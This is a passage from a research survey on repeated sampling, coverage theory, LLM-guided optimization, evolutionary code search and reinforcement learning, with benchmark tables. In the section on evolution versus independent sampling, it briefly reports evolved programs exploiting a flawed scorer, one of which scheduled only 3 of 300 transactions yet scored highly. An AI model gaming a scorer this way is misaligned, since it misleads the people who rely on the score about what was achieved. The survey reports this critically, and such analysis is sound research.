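Thinking raised the average of C for both models on all five benchmarks, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH-500. A higher C makes voting less useful, because wrong answers that agree are harder to outvote. But thinking also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly canceled out, and voting captured about a quarter of the available improvement on MATH-500 whether or not the models used thinking.

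Giving confident answers more weight didn't solve the problem. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none did significantly better than plain voting. Taking more samples doesn't solve it either. When Brown and colleagues increased the samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 with Llama-3-8B on MATH, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But they also tried choosing an answer without a checker, by voting or by scoring with another model, and the accuracy of those methods rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

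An imperfect checker can also override a correct majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts "rescues", which replace a wrong answer with a right one, separately from "regressions", which do the reverse. In tests that executed programs, settings with similar gains in accuracy differed in how many regressions they caused.

### Ten attempts in common and less common languages

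*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open models on the same programming contest problems in 12 languages. The main comparison uses problems released between February and May 2025. Every program had to pass hidden tests, so a checker was available.

| Model | Language | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Python | 71.1% | 87.0% |
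| GPT-OSS-120B | Rust | 70.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Scala | 54.1% | 84.0% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | Python | 64.4% | 84.0% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | C++ | 44.2% | 76.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | Rust | 2.8% | 18.3% |

With ten attempts, GPT-OSS's gap between Python and Scala shrank from 17 points to 3, and Nemotron's gap between Python and C++ shrank from 20 to 8. But Nemotron's gap between Python and Rust grew from 62 points to 66. Its Rust score rose more than sixfold, so many more attempts might eventually narrow that gap, but ten are not enough when the initial chance of success is so low.

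Rust is a well-known language, and GPT-OSS performs as well in it as in Python. Nemotron probably scores low on Rust because of its own training, which Ivanova and colleagues say lacked explicit work in multiple programming languages. The amount of public Rust code would therefore be a poor guide to how much repeated attempts help Nemotron.

*PROBE* (2026) describes a similar pattern with up to five attempts in five programming languages. Extra attempts helped every model modestly. Rust was always the hardest language, and the gap between it and the other languages was much larger for smaller models.

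Evidence on repeated attempts in rarer languages is limited. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) gives first-attempt results for DeepSeek-V3, which solved 79.8% of problems in Python, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. If every Racket problem had the same 20.8% chance, ten independent attempts would solve 90% of them. The true figure is probably much lower because the chance of success varies so much between problems.

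### Where independence fails

An average chance of success can be misleading. *Multi-LCB* reports that GPT-OSS had an average 71.1% chance of solving a Python problem in one attempt, but 13% of the problems remained unsolved after ten. If every problem had had a 71.1% chance, ten attempts would have solved practically all of them, so some must have had a chance close to zero. Samples can be independent for any one problem, but their results are linked across a benchmark, because a first failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

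Ivanova and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, which keeps the model close to its most likely tokens and makes its attempts more alike. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, but some of the differences are mistakes.

*Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) studies repeated sampling in diffusion language models, which build up a text over several passes. Independent samples often repeated the same failure, so pass@k soon leveled off. The paper's method, ODD, penalizes samples for resembling one another. Pass@k was consistently higher with ODD on a math test and a programming test with up to 16 samples. ODD helps by making the attempts depend on one another. Attempts are also dependent when a model receives feedback on earlier ones.

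### The coverage profile

A model's average score on one attempt doesn't reveal how many problems have a negligible chance of success. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that does, called the coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that P_data(y | x) / P_model(y | x) ≥ N.

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer, both drawn at random from the distribution behind the training data. P_data and P_model are the probabilities that this distribution and the model give to the answer. Cov_N is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer a probability at least N times lower than the data distribution does, so a lower Cov_N is better. The name can be confusing because Brown and colleagues use "coverage" to mean pass@k.

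Suppose each prompt has one right answer and the data always gives it, so P_data is 1. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on 90% of prompts, 0.02 on 8%, and 0.0001 on the remaining 2%. The ratios of P_data to the model's probability are 2, 50 and 10,000.

| N | Cov_N | Failure rate with N samples and a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 2% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.8% |
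| 100,000 | 0% | almost 0% |

The failure rate stays close to Cov_N because N samples usually include an answer whose probability is well above 1/N, but not one whose probability is well below 1/N. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 barely helps because the remaining 2% of prompts need about 10,000 samples.

Chen and colleagues prove this connection for best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. They compare best-of-N with a reference source of good answers, which they also use to measure Cov. If Cov_M is at most one half, 2M ln(1/ε) samples are enough to keep best-of-N's shortfall below Cov_M + ε. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, 922 samples are enough, and the shortfall in the example is at most 3 points.

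They also prove a lower bound on the shortfall, which is that for any model, there is some task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. In the example, this would be at least 1 point with 50 samples. The bound is for a worst-case task, and a task that accepts many different answers may be much easier. Both results assume that the scorer is always right.

### Why prediction loss is a poor guide

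Pretraining reduces average loss, so a lower loss should also improve the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e),

where log is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P_data / P_model) over whole answers. It is the part of the loss that a perfect model would eliminate.

In the example, KL is 0.9 × log 2 + 0.08 × log 50 + 0.02 × log 10,000, or about 1.12. For N = 100, log(N/e) is about 3.61, so the bound is 1.12/3.61, or 31%, while the true value is 2%. The bound gets looser for long answers because KL adds up over tokens. An average excess loss of 0.01 per token gives a KL of 10 for a 1,000-token answer. The bound is then 277%, which is uninformative because the true value can't exceed 100%.

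The actual profile can be much better than this bound. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, KL rose in proportion to the length of the answers while Cov_N stayed about the same. They also prove that, under certain conditions, training on next-token prediction can produce a good profile even when KL is very large.

The profile can also get worse while the loss improves. Chen and colleagues showed this with a small GPT-2-style model that had to find paths through graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, but only one counted as correct. In 90% of the graphs, one rule determined the correct path, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn.

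The model first trained on an equal mix of these two classes and a third, then on the 90/10 mix. During this second stage, KL kept falling. Cov_N improved until partway through, when the model handled both classes about equally well, then got worse as the model lost its ability to handle the rarer class.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model can't tell the classes apart and divides its probability between the two rules.

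| Probability of the common rule | Average loss (natural log) | Success on one attempt | Success in five attempts | Rare class, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 82% | 94.1% | 41.0% |

Moving to 90% halves the loss and greatly improves the first attempt, but it lowers the success rate over five attempts. Cov_5 rises from zero to 10% because the model now gives the rare rule only a tenth of its probability. In the experiment, KL and Cov_N predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but Cov_N predicted it better for large N.

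The conflict is unusually sharp in this experiment because the model can't tell which rule applies. A request for Racket code names the language, so a model doesn't have to choose between Racket and Python in the same way. Limited capacity could still force a similar trade-off between common and rare material, as it did in Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. The graph experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real pretraining.

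### What the theory assumes

The most important assumption is that the training data contains good answers with reasonable probability. If the data distribution gives a correct answer 10% of the time, Chen and colleagues' result allows an error of up to ten times Cov_N/10, so a Cov_N/10 of 0.5% could mean an error of 5%. If correct answers have a probability of one in a million, the guarantee is worthless. The theory explains how a model can learn good answers from its training data, but not how it finds answers that no one has written, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

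The main results also assume that some setting of the model could reproduce the data distribution exactly, and that the prompts the model receives in use follow the same distribution as those in training. Chen and colleagues show that both assumptions can be relaxed to some extent. The profile is stricter than many tasks require, because it applies to the whole response, including any thinking. A model may reach the right final answer by a route the data rarely contains.

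Researchers usually can't calculate a real model's profile because P_data is unknown. A corpus contains samples from that distribution but not the probability of each possible answer. The exception is distillation, where a model learns from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

Chen and colleagues suggest a practical way to choose among saved versions of a model. For each pair, a developer counts the training examples to which one version gives at least N times as much probability as the other, then picks the version that does best in its worst comparison. In the graph experiment, this method chose a version with better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL.

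## Search with feedback in familiar and unfamiliar domains

When a model has almost no chance of solving a problem, a hundred independent attempts will usually all fail. Feedback can raise that chance, because a model that sees why its last program failed can write a better one. In one 2026 study, however, five rounds of feedback generally raised the share of correct programs in a common programming language but lowered it in a rare one. Thin pretraining coverage of the rare language may be part of the reason. Other experiments suggest that the results also depend on whether the model can run its own code and whether the search keeps its best attempt so far.

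### What changes between attempts

In search with feedback, a method repeatedly proposes a candidate, such as a program or a list of settings, a test scores it, and the method uses the score to choose the next candidate. In black-box optimization, the method has access to the scores but not to the formula or process that produces them. Each test may require minutes of computing or a laboratory experiment, so the number of tests is usually limited.

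Redko and colleagues describe all such methods with one equation. At step k, a method has parameters θₖ and a context cₖ, and proposes

xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ, cₖ).

The test returns a result yₖ₊₁. A classical optimizer has no context and records what it learns in its parameters:

xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ), θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁),

where U is a fixed update rule. In CMA-ES, a widely used classical optimizer, the parameters describe a cloud of likely candidates by its center, its size and its shape. As results come in, the update rule moves the cloud toward the better candidates and reshapes it.

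A much simpler optimizer shows the principle. Its only parameters are a position and a step size. It tries the point one step ahead. If the loss is lower there, it moves to that point and doubles the step. Otherwise, it stays where it is and halves the step. In this example, the hidden loss is (x − 7)² and the search starts at x = 2, where the loss is 25.

| Trial | Position and step before | Proposal | Loss | Position and step after |
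|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 16 | 3 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 and 4 |
| 3 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 and 2 |
| 4 | 5 and 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 and 4 |

With a language model, the weights θ stay fixed and the results go into the context:

xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ), cₖ₊₁ = π(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁),

where π is the surrounding program that decides what the model will see next. After trial 3, a model could notice that 5 and 9 have the same loss, guess that the function is a parabola, and propose 7 at once. On a function with another shape, the same guess would be misleading. Redko and colleagues argue that feedback can change what a model sees but not how it interprets it, so search should go well when the prior fits the task and badly when it doesn't.

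The equations alone don't prove this, because a model could in principle carry out an optimizer's calculations in its context, or write a program that does, without any change to its weights. Only experiments can show how well models do either in practice.

### Fifty trials on unknown functions

Redko and colleagues gave three models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) 50 trials on each of 296 problems. The models saw the allowed range and their earlier proposals and losses, but not the function. Some problems used synthetic functions, which were random combinations of powers, sines and cosines. In the physical problems, the model had to find two hidden numbers in the equation of a spring, a pendulum or a similar system. The rest came from BBOB, a standard collection of test functions. The table compares the models' average results with those of CMA-ES.

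| Problems | Wins for the model | Wins for CMA-ES | Explored share, model | Explored share, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions, two dimensions | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| Physical systems, two dimensions | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| BBOB, two dimensions | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| BBOB, five dimensions | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The explored share is an estimate of how much of the search space an optimizer has probed. The researchers drew a ball around the average of all the proposals, just large enough to reach the farthest one, and divided the ball's volume by that of the search space. Because a single distant proposal can greatly enlarge the ball, this measures how far the search reached more than how thorough it was.

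The models searched greedily, staying close to the best point they had found. In a separate test, the researchers gave them ten random points with their losses and asked for five more. The next proposal was always close to the best of the ten, even when the prompt asked for Bayesian optimization, which also deliberately tests uncertain regions. Extra trials didn't help the models catch up. On the five-dimensional problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost to CMA-ES by 36 to 12 after 50 trials and by 43 to 5 after 100.

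Redko and colleagues attribute the models' success on synthetic functions to the functions' many good points, which a greedy search can reach from almost anywhere. The physical problems have isolated optima. This explanation is plausible because the loss on a synthetic function was the absolute value of a formula F(x, y). If F changes sign within the search area, it equals zero along whole curves, and every point on those curves has zero loss.

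The outcome depends more on the structure of the problem than on the model's familiarity with it. The models did best on random formulas that no corpus is likely to contain, and worse on springs and pendulums, which physics textbooks cover. They didn't know which physical equation applied, so they had little chance to use that coverage. The experiment is good evidence that these models search narrowly, but weak evidence about the effect of pretraining coverage.

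### Familiar functions in disguise

A better test of familiarity disguises a problem without essentially changing it. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) did this with five functions common in the optimization literature. They reordered, flipped and stretched the axes and rescaled the losses, then gave Claude Opus 5 a budget of 120 evaluations on the plain and disguised versions.

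Bayesian optimization did about equally well on the plain and disguised versions, so the disguise had not made the problems much harder for it. Opus 5 did worse on the disguised versions, especially those with more dimensions. When it proposed one point at a time, it found the exact optimum on the plain versions of two functions, Ackley and Rastrigin, but never on the disguised ones. Its reasoning showed that it did better on the plain versions because it recognized a function from the first few values and then used what it knew about the function's shape.

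Even so, Opus 5 beat Bayesian optimization on most of the ten tasks, so it must have won on at least one disguised function. Hu and colleagues also had it design molecules for 23 goals, with 210 evaluations each. Its ten best molecules averaged 0.596, about the same as the 0.590 for GenMol, a specialist model trained on drug-like molecules. ExLLM, which builds a more elaborate search around a language model, scored 0.738.

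Tools can make up for some of language models' weakness in numerical search. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model either read the history and named the next candidate, much as in Redko and colleagues' tests, or worked as an agent that could also run Python, analyze earlier results and build its own tools before choosing.

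The agent outscored the model without tools in all five domains tested, and the best classical optimizer in four. On BBOB functions, the agent scored 0.661, compared with 0.460 for the model without tools and 0.592 for the best classical method. The exception was database tuning, where a classical method scored 0.660 and the agent 0.525. The budget counted only evaluations of candidates, not the agent's computing and model calls, which suits problems where each test takes a lot of time or money.

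The model's weights were fixed in both conditions, so fixed weights can't fully explain why models without tools search badly. An agent can put the changing part of the search into a program, as coding agents did when they used Python to keep track of Brainfuck's memory cells.

### Five rounds in CUDA and TVM IR

In their other main experiment, Redko and colleagues compared a common and a rare programming language more directly. Models wrote kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, in CUDA and in TVM IR, a language internal to the TVM compiler. Public code counts and the output entropy of two of the models both suggest that TVM IR was less familiar.

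The tasks came from KernelBench, with 100 kernels at each of two difficulty levels. The researchers used both the original input sizes and much smaller ones. In each round, the model wrote a kernel, and further model calls turned any errors or timings into advice for the next round. The table shows the percentage of kernels that compiled and gave correct results in the first and fifth rounds.

| Input size and level | gpt-oss, CUDA | gpt-oss, TVM IR | Qwen3-Coder-Next, CUDA | Qwen3-Coder-Next, TVM IR | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CUDA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, TVM IR |
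|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, level 1 | 55 → 54 | 28 → 24 | 13 → 19 | 48 → 35 | 62 → 66 | 60 → 50 |
| Original, level 2 | 44 → 60 | 34 → 25 | 2 → 14 | 47 → 32 | 43 → 73 | 44 → 35 |
| Small, level 1 | 41 → 53 | 62 → 58 | 24 → 29 | 58 → 46 | 47 → 59 | 78 → 67 |
| Small, level 2 | 33 → 44 | 65 → 35 | 6 → 17 | 69 → 60 | 35 → 56 | 77 → 49 |

The share of correct kernels rose in 11 of 12 comparisons for CUDA and fell in all 12 for TVM IR. Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when a model knows the language well and destabilizes its work when it doesn't. They acknowledge that they can't make a firm causal claim, because the two tasks differ in more than the rarity of the language.

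For CUDA, the model had to translate a program from PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. For TVM IR, it received a correct but slow TVM IR program and a long guide to the syntax, and had to make the program faster. This difference helps explain why the first TVM IR program was correct more often than the first CUDA program in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

The instructions may also explain some of the decline. The TVM prompt required the model to change the code every time, and each change can break a program that already works. The CUDA prompts also asked for further optimization of correct programs, but more of the first CUDA programs were broken, so the model had more to repair using feedback.

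TVM IR looks better when the measure is speed. On small inputs, between 23% and 57% of the fifth-round TVM programs were both correct and faster than the output of PyTorch's compiler, compared with at most 2% of the CUDA programs. TVM's compiler and the correct starting program may explain much of the difference, but a user who wanted fast code would still have done better with TVM IR, the rarer language.

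The table also covers only the program written in each round, but a user may keep a program from another round. Suppose a model solves six of ten tasks in the first round and four in the fifth, including one it had not solved before. A loop that saves every correct program then finishes with at least seven solutions, although the success rate has fallen. Redko and colleagues' cumulative counts are consistent with this pattern, since more TVM than CUDA kernels improved on their first version at some point in the five rounds, even though the average TVM program got worse.

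The feedback loop also did better by those counts than an alternative that wrote five kernels independently and then a sixth based on feedback on all five. The researchers conclude that many small corrections work better than one large one. But the loop had four chances to improve on its first kernel, while only the sixth kernel counted for the alternative, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of working in sequence.

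### Small inputs and repeated settings

TVM comes with a classical optimizer, MetaSchedule. It makes many variants of a kernel, predicts their speed with a statistical model, runs the most promising ones on the hardware and updates its predictions with the results. MetaSchedule and the language models started from the same TVM programs. They were roughly even at the original input sizes, but at the small sizes MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65–71% of cases, depending on the language model.

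Redko and colleagues suggest that models reuse settings suited to common input sizes when writing code for other sizes. They had models write CUDA kernels for three operations, each at ten input sizes, and examined settings such as the number of parallel threads. The models used much the same settings at every size. About 80% of the kernels for one operation used 256 threads, and stating the size more prominently in the prompt made no difference.

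The researchers then measured what this habit costs by trying other settings at each size.

| Operation and input size | Best setting | Models' usual setting | Slowdown from the usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 32 × 512 | 64 threads | 256 threads | 1.01 times |
| Softmax, 256 × 4,096 | 256 threads | 256 threads | none |
| Softmax, 1,024 × 16,384 | 1,024 threads | 256 threads | 1.76 times |
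| Matrix multiplication, 32 × 32 × 32 | tiles of 16/8/64 | tiles of 32/32/32 | 1.03 times |
| Matrix multiplication, 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | tiles of 64/64/64 | tiles of 32/32/32 | 1.67 times |

The models clearly failed to adapt to the input size, but this hurt performance substantially only for large inputs. For the smallest inputs, the usual settings were within 3% of the best. Those settings are therefore a doubtful explanation for MetaSchedule's advantage on small kernels, although the settings that matter in TVM IR could differ. The small sizes may also be familiar. One is a matrix multiplication with dimensions of 128, 512 and 256, which are common in programming examples.

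Models also searched narrowly in CUDA, the familiar language, despite its good coverage in pretraining. In another test, the CUDA code stayed the same and gpt-oss-120b chose only the settings, with 50 trials for each of 18 workloads. A classical optimizer called TPE, which estimates where good and bad settings tend to lie, found faster settings for 14 of the workloads. For softmax, 84% of the model's proposed thread counts fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% of TPE's.

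### Language models in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search selects some of the better candidates from a collection, uses a language model to edit or combine them, tests the results and keeps the best. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two well-known systems of this kind, found new mathematical constructions by evolving programs.

A greedy style can be an advantage in search with feedback. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks, such as planning routes and writing rules for packing bins. Models that gave better answers without any search usually got better final results too, but some with nearly the same starting ability got very different ones. How often a model improved on the best candidate so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its starting ability did, while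 the novelty of its candidates explained almost none.

The best optimizers made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region, while weaker ones kept wandering. This result follows partly from the setup, because all runs on a task began with the same candidates, so a run could only finish higher by improving along the way. Better evidence comes from runs in which the researchers mixed models to change how reliably the search refined its candidates, and the results changed as they had predicted. However, the 15 models are fairly old and include GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5.

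*PRECOCIAL* gives some idea of how much the prior shapes the first candidates. In this method (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 writes a program that generates artificial training data, and the program's score depends on how well a small model trained on that data then learns real text or code. In the first programs, 80–89% of the data came from kinds of rules that people had already designed. The paper attributes this to the language model's prior, but the prompt had listed those same kinds of rules, so the figure may reflect the prompt as much as the model's weights.

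After nine rewrites, the small model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was about 4% lower than with the first program. It was lower in 30 of 36 paired runs. Most of the gain came in the first five rewrites. The search discarded any rewrite that made the score worse. Random edits to the first program brought almost no improvement.

Keeping the best candidate has benefits beyond preventing losses. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared two loops that gave a model feedback on failures. One always revised the original prompt or program, and the other revised the best version so far. In many of the tasks, the model had to discover rules it couldn't know in advance, such as the names of the six queues a company sends customer messages to.

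Revising the best prompt raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on average across the seven main tasks. With this method, showing the model just four failures per round worked better than starting over each round with a summary of all the failures. Once a prompt contains the rule for one kind of message, those messages no longer appear among the failures, and others take their place. The saved prompt therefore plays the same role as θₖ in a classical optimizer, and it can contain facts that pretraining never covered.

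But the model has to write down the facts it gets from feedback. On a task with 12 hidden category names, accuracy rose from 37% to 86% when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to copy those facts into the prompt. Several of the tasks were designed so that rules had to accumulate, which favors this approach. On a translation task where the original prompt already listed all the options, adding the same sentence lowered accuracy by 6 points.

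### Evolution or fresh samples

Evolutionary search is worth its complexity only if it beats drawing independent samples and keeping the best. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an equal budget for the two methods.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares search methods on nine open-ended mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A slightly more elaborate method, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected the results.

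Knowledge supplied by people often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, evolution and both simple methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem in a better form, all three methods reached 0.3482.

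The number of runs can also change which method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, EvoX ranked last based on a single run but first based on the best of 40. Some methods stopped improving after 40 to 60 rounds, so their remaining rounds would have been better used for new runs.

The same team then compared evolution with independent sampling in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each new candidate used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. The table shows how much higher the three methods scored than independent sampling, first with equal numbers of candidates and then with equal numbers of tokens.

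| Task | Advantage with equal candidates | Advantage with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points so that no three form a small triangle) | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Planning data transfers between cloud regions | 2–6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles into a square | 2–4% | 1–4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3–4% | 2–4% |
| Scheduling work on language model servers | 0% | 0% |

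These figures exclude programs that exploited flaws in the scorer. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method appeared to score five times as high as sampling, but its best program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted it. Search with a faulty scorer tends to find programs that exploit the fault, and evolution then spreads the exploit to later candidates.

The comparison may understate what longer evolutionary runs can achieve. Evolution was still improving when the token budget ran out, while sampling had nearly leveled off on most tasks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clearer advantage for evolution on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. With 64 candidates per run, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But that study gave both methods the same number of candidates,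 which favors evolution if its prompts are longer.

Whether evolutionary search is worth using therefore seems to depend mainly on the task. If a fresh sample is often nearly as good as the best known answer, sampling is more efficient. Evolution seems better suited to the Heilbronn problem, where progress comes from a long series of small improvements and a single attempt is unlikely to produce a top solution.

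### Combining a model with a classical optimizer

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents Centaur, which combines a language model's knowledge with CMA-ES's ability to learn from each trial. CMA-ES proposes a candidate for each trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives that candidate, the center, size and shape of CMA-ES's search distribution, the five best candidates and the last 20 results, and may replace the proposed candidate with its own. CMA-ES then updates its parameters from the result, even when the language model chose the candidate.

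In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit graphics chips, and chose a setting that uses less memory. The result was the best so far in that run. CMA-ES works only from numbers and scores, so it does not favor powers of two.

Ferreira and colleagues tested Centaur on choosing 14 settings for training a small language model. Each method had 24 hours of training time, and the researchers averaged three runs. The starting settings gave a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte of text.

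| Method | Best loss (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Random choice | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Pretraining should cover the training of language models well, yet Qwen on its own did worse than random choice. It rarely ran out of memory because it stayed close to where it started. Redko and colleagues saw the same narrow search. With Qwen, Centaur's lead over TPE was much smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead was larger with Opus, but three runs on a single task are not enough to show how general that lead is.

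Centaur's loss was lowest, between 0.974 and 0.977, when the language model controlled 10–50% of trials. At 80%, the loss rose to 0.985 with a very small Qwen model and 0.990 with the larger one. In the one run that the researchers examined closely, the language model made 32% of the proposals but produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded less often than those of CMA-ES.

Centaur helped less on Redko and colleagues' unknown functions. It beat the plain language model by 67 to 33 on physical systems and by 38 to 10 on five-dimensional BBOB problems, but CMA-ES alone beat the language model by only slightly smaller margins. The language model had no information about what the numbers meant, so its knowledge added little.

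Giving an agent a classical optimizer as an optional tool is less reliable. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, suggestions from Bayesian optimization raised the agent's score on one database task from 0.503 to 0.680 but lowered it on another from 0.460 to 0.315. The average over eight tasks fell slightly, from 0.589 to 0.574. It sometimes worked better to have the agent make the early choices and a numerical optimizer take over from there.

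## Adding coverage through further training

Further training changes a model's weights, unlike documents, repeated attempts or feedback, so it can add knowledge and skills that pretraining didn't provide. Reinforcement learning, the main method for improving reasoning, strengthens answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. A model that never succeeds at a task usually needs to train on examples first. Small-scale experiments suggest that examples from a specialist subject often help more if they are included in pretraining.

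### Learning from eight answers

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model samples several answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each answer with the others in its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for an answer's advantage:

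Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε).

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantages for a group of eight answers are as follows.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
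|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model. If only one succeeds, it gets a large advantage, so training strongly reinforces a rare solution once the model produces it. But a model with a 1% chance of success per answer produces a success in only about one group in 13, and a model with a one-in-a-million chance does so in about one group in 125,000. Like repeated attempts, reinforcement learning therefore works poorly when the model is very unlikely to produce a correct answer, a weakness the coverage profile measures.

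A model that has never solved a problem may begin to solve it after learning a useful step from easier ones.

### Sharpening or new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after this training, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics test Minerva, one 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

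An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Base models also assigned high probability to solutions written by the trained models, which suggests that the base models could have produced those solutions themselves. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. Results on code, where lucky guesses are rare, were similar.

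Distillation, in the form of training on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised performance at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning on a much larger scale could also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

Later work shows that the training may need to change only a small share of a model's token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Whenever its most likely next token differed from that of its reinforcement-trained version, they used the trained version's token. Reinforcement training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and these substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of that gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% by itself.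 With 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

Changing 4% of the tokens can alter much more of a solution, because each changed token affects everything after it. The mixture's solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Using the base model's most likely token at the same positions gave only 14.7%, so the specific tokens the trained model selected mattered.

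Other studies report new abilities after further training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning.

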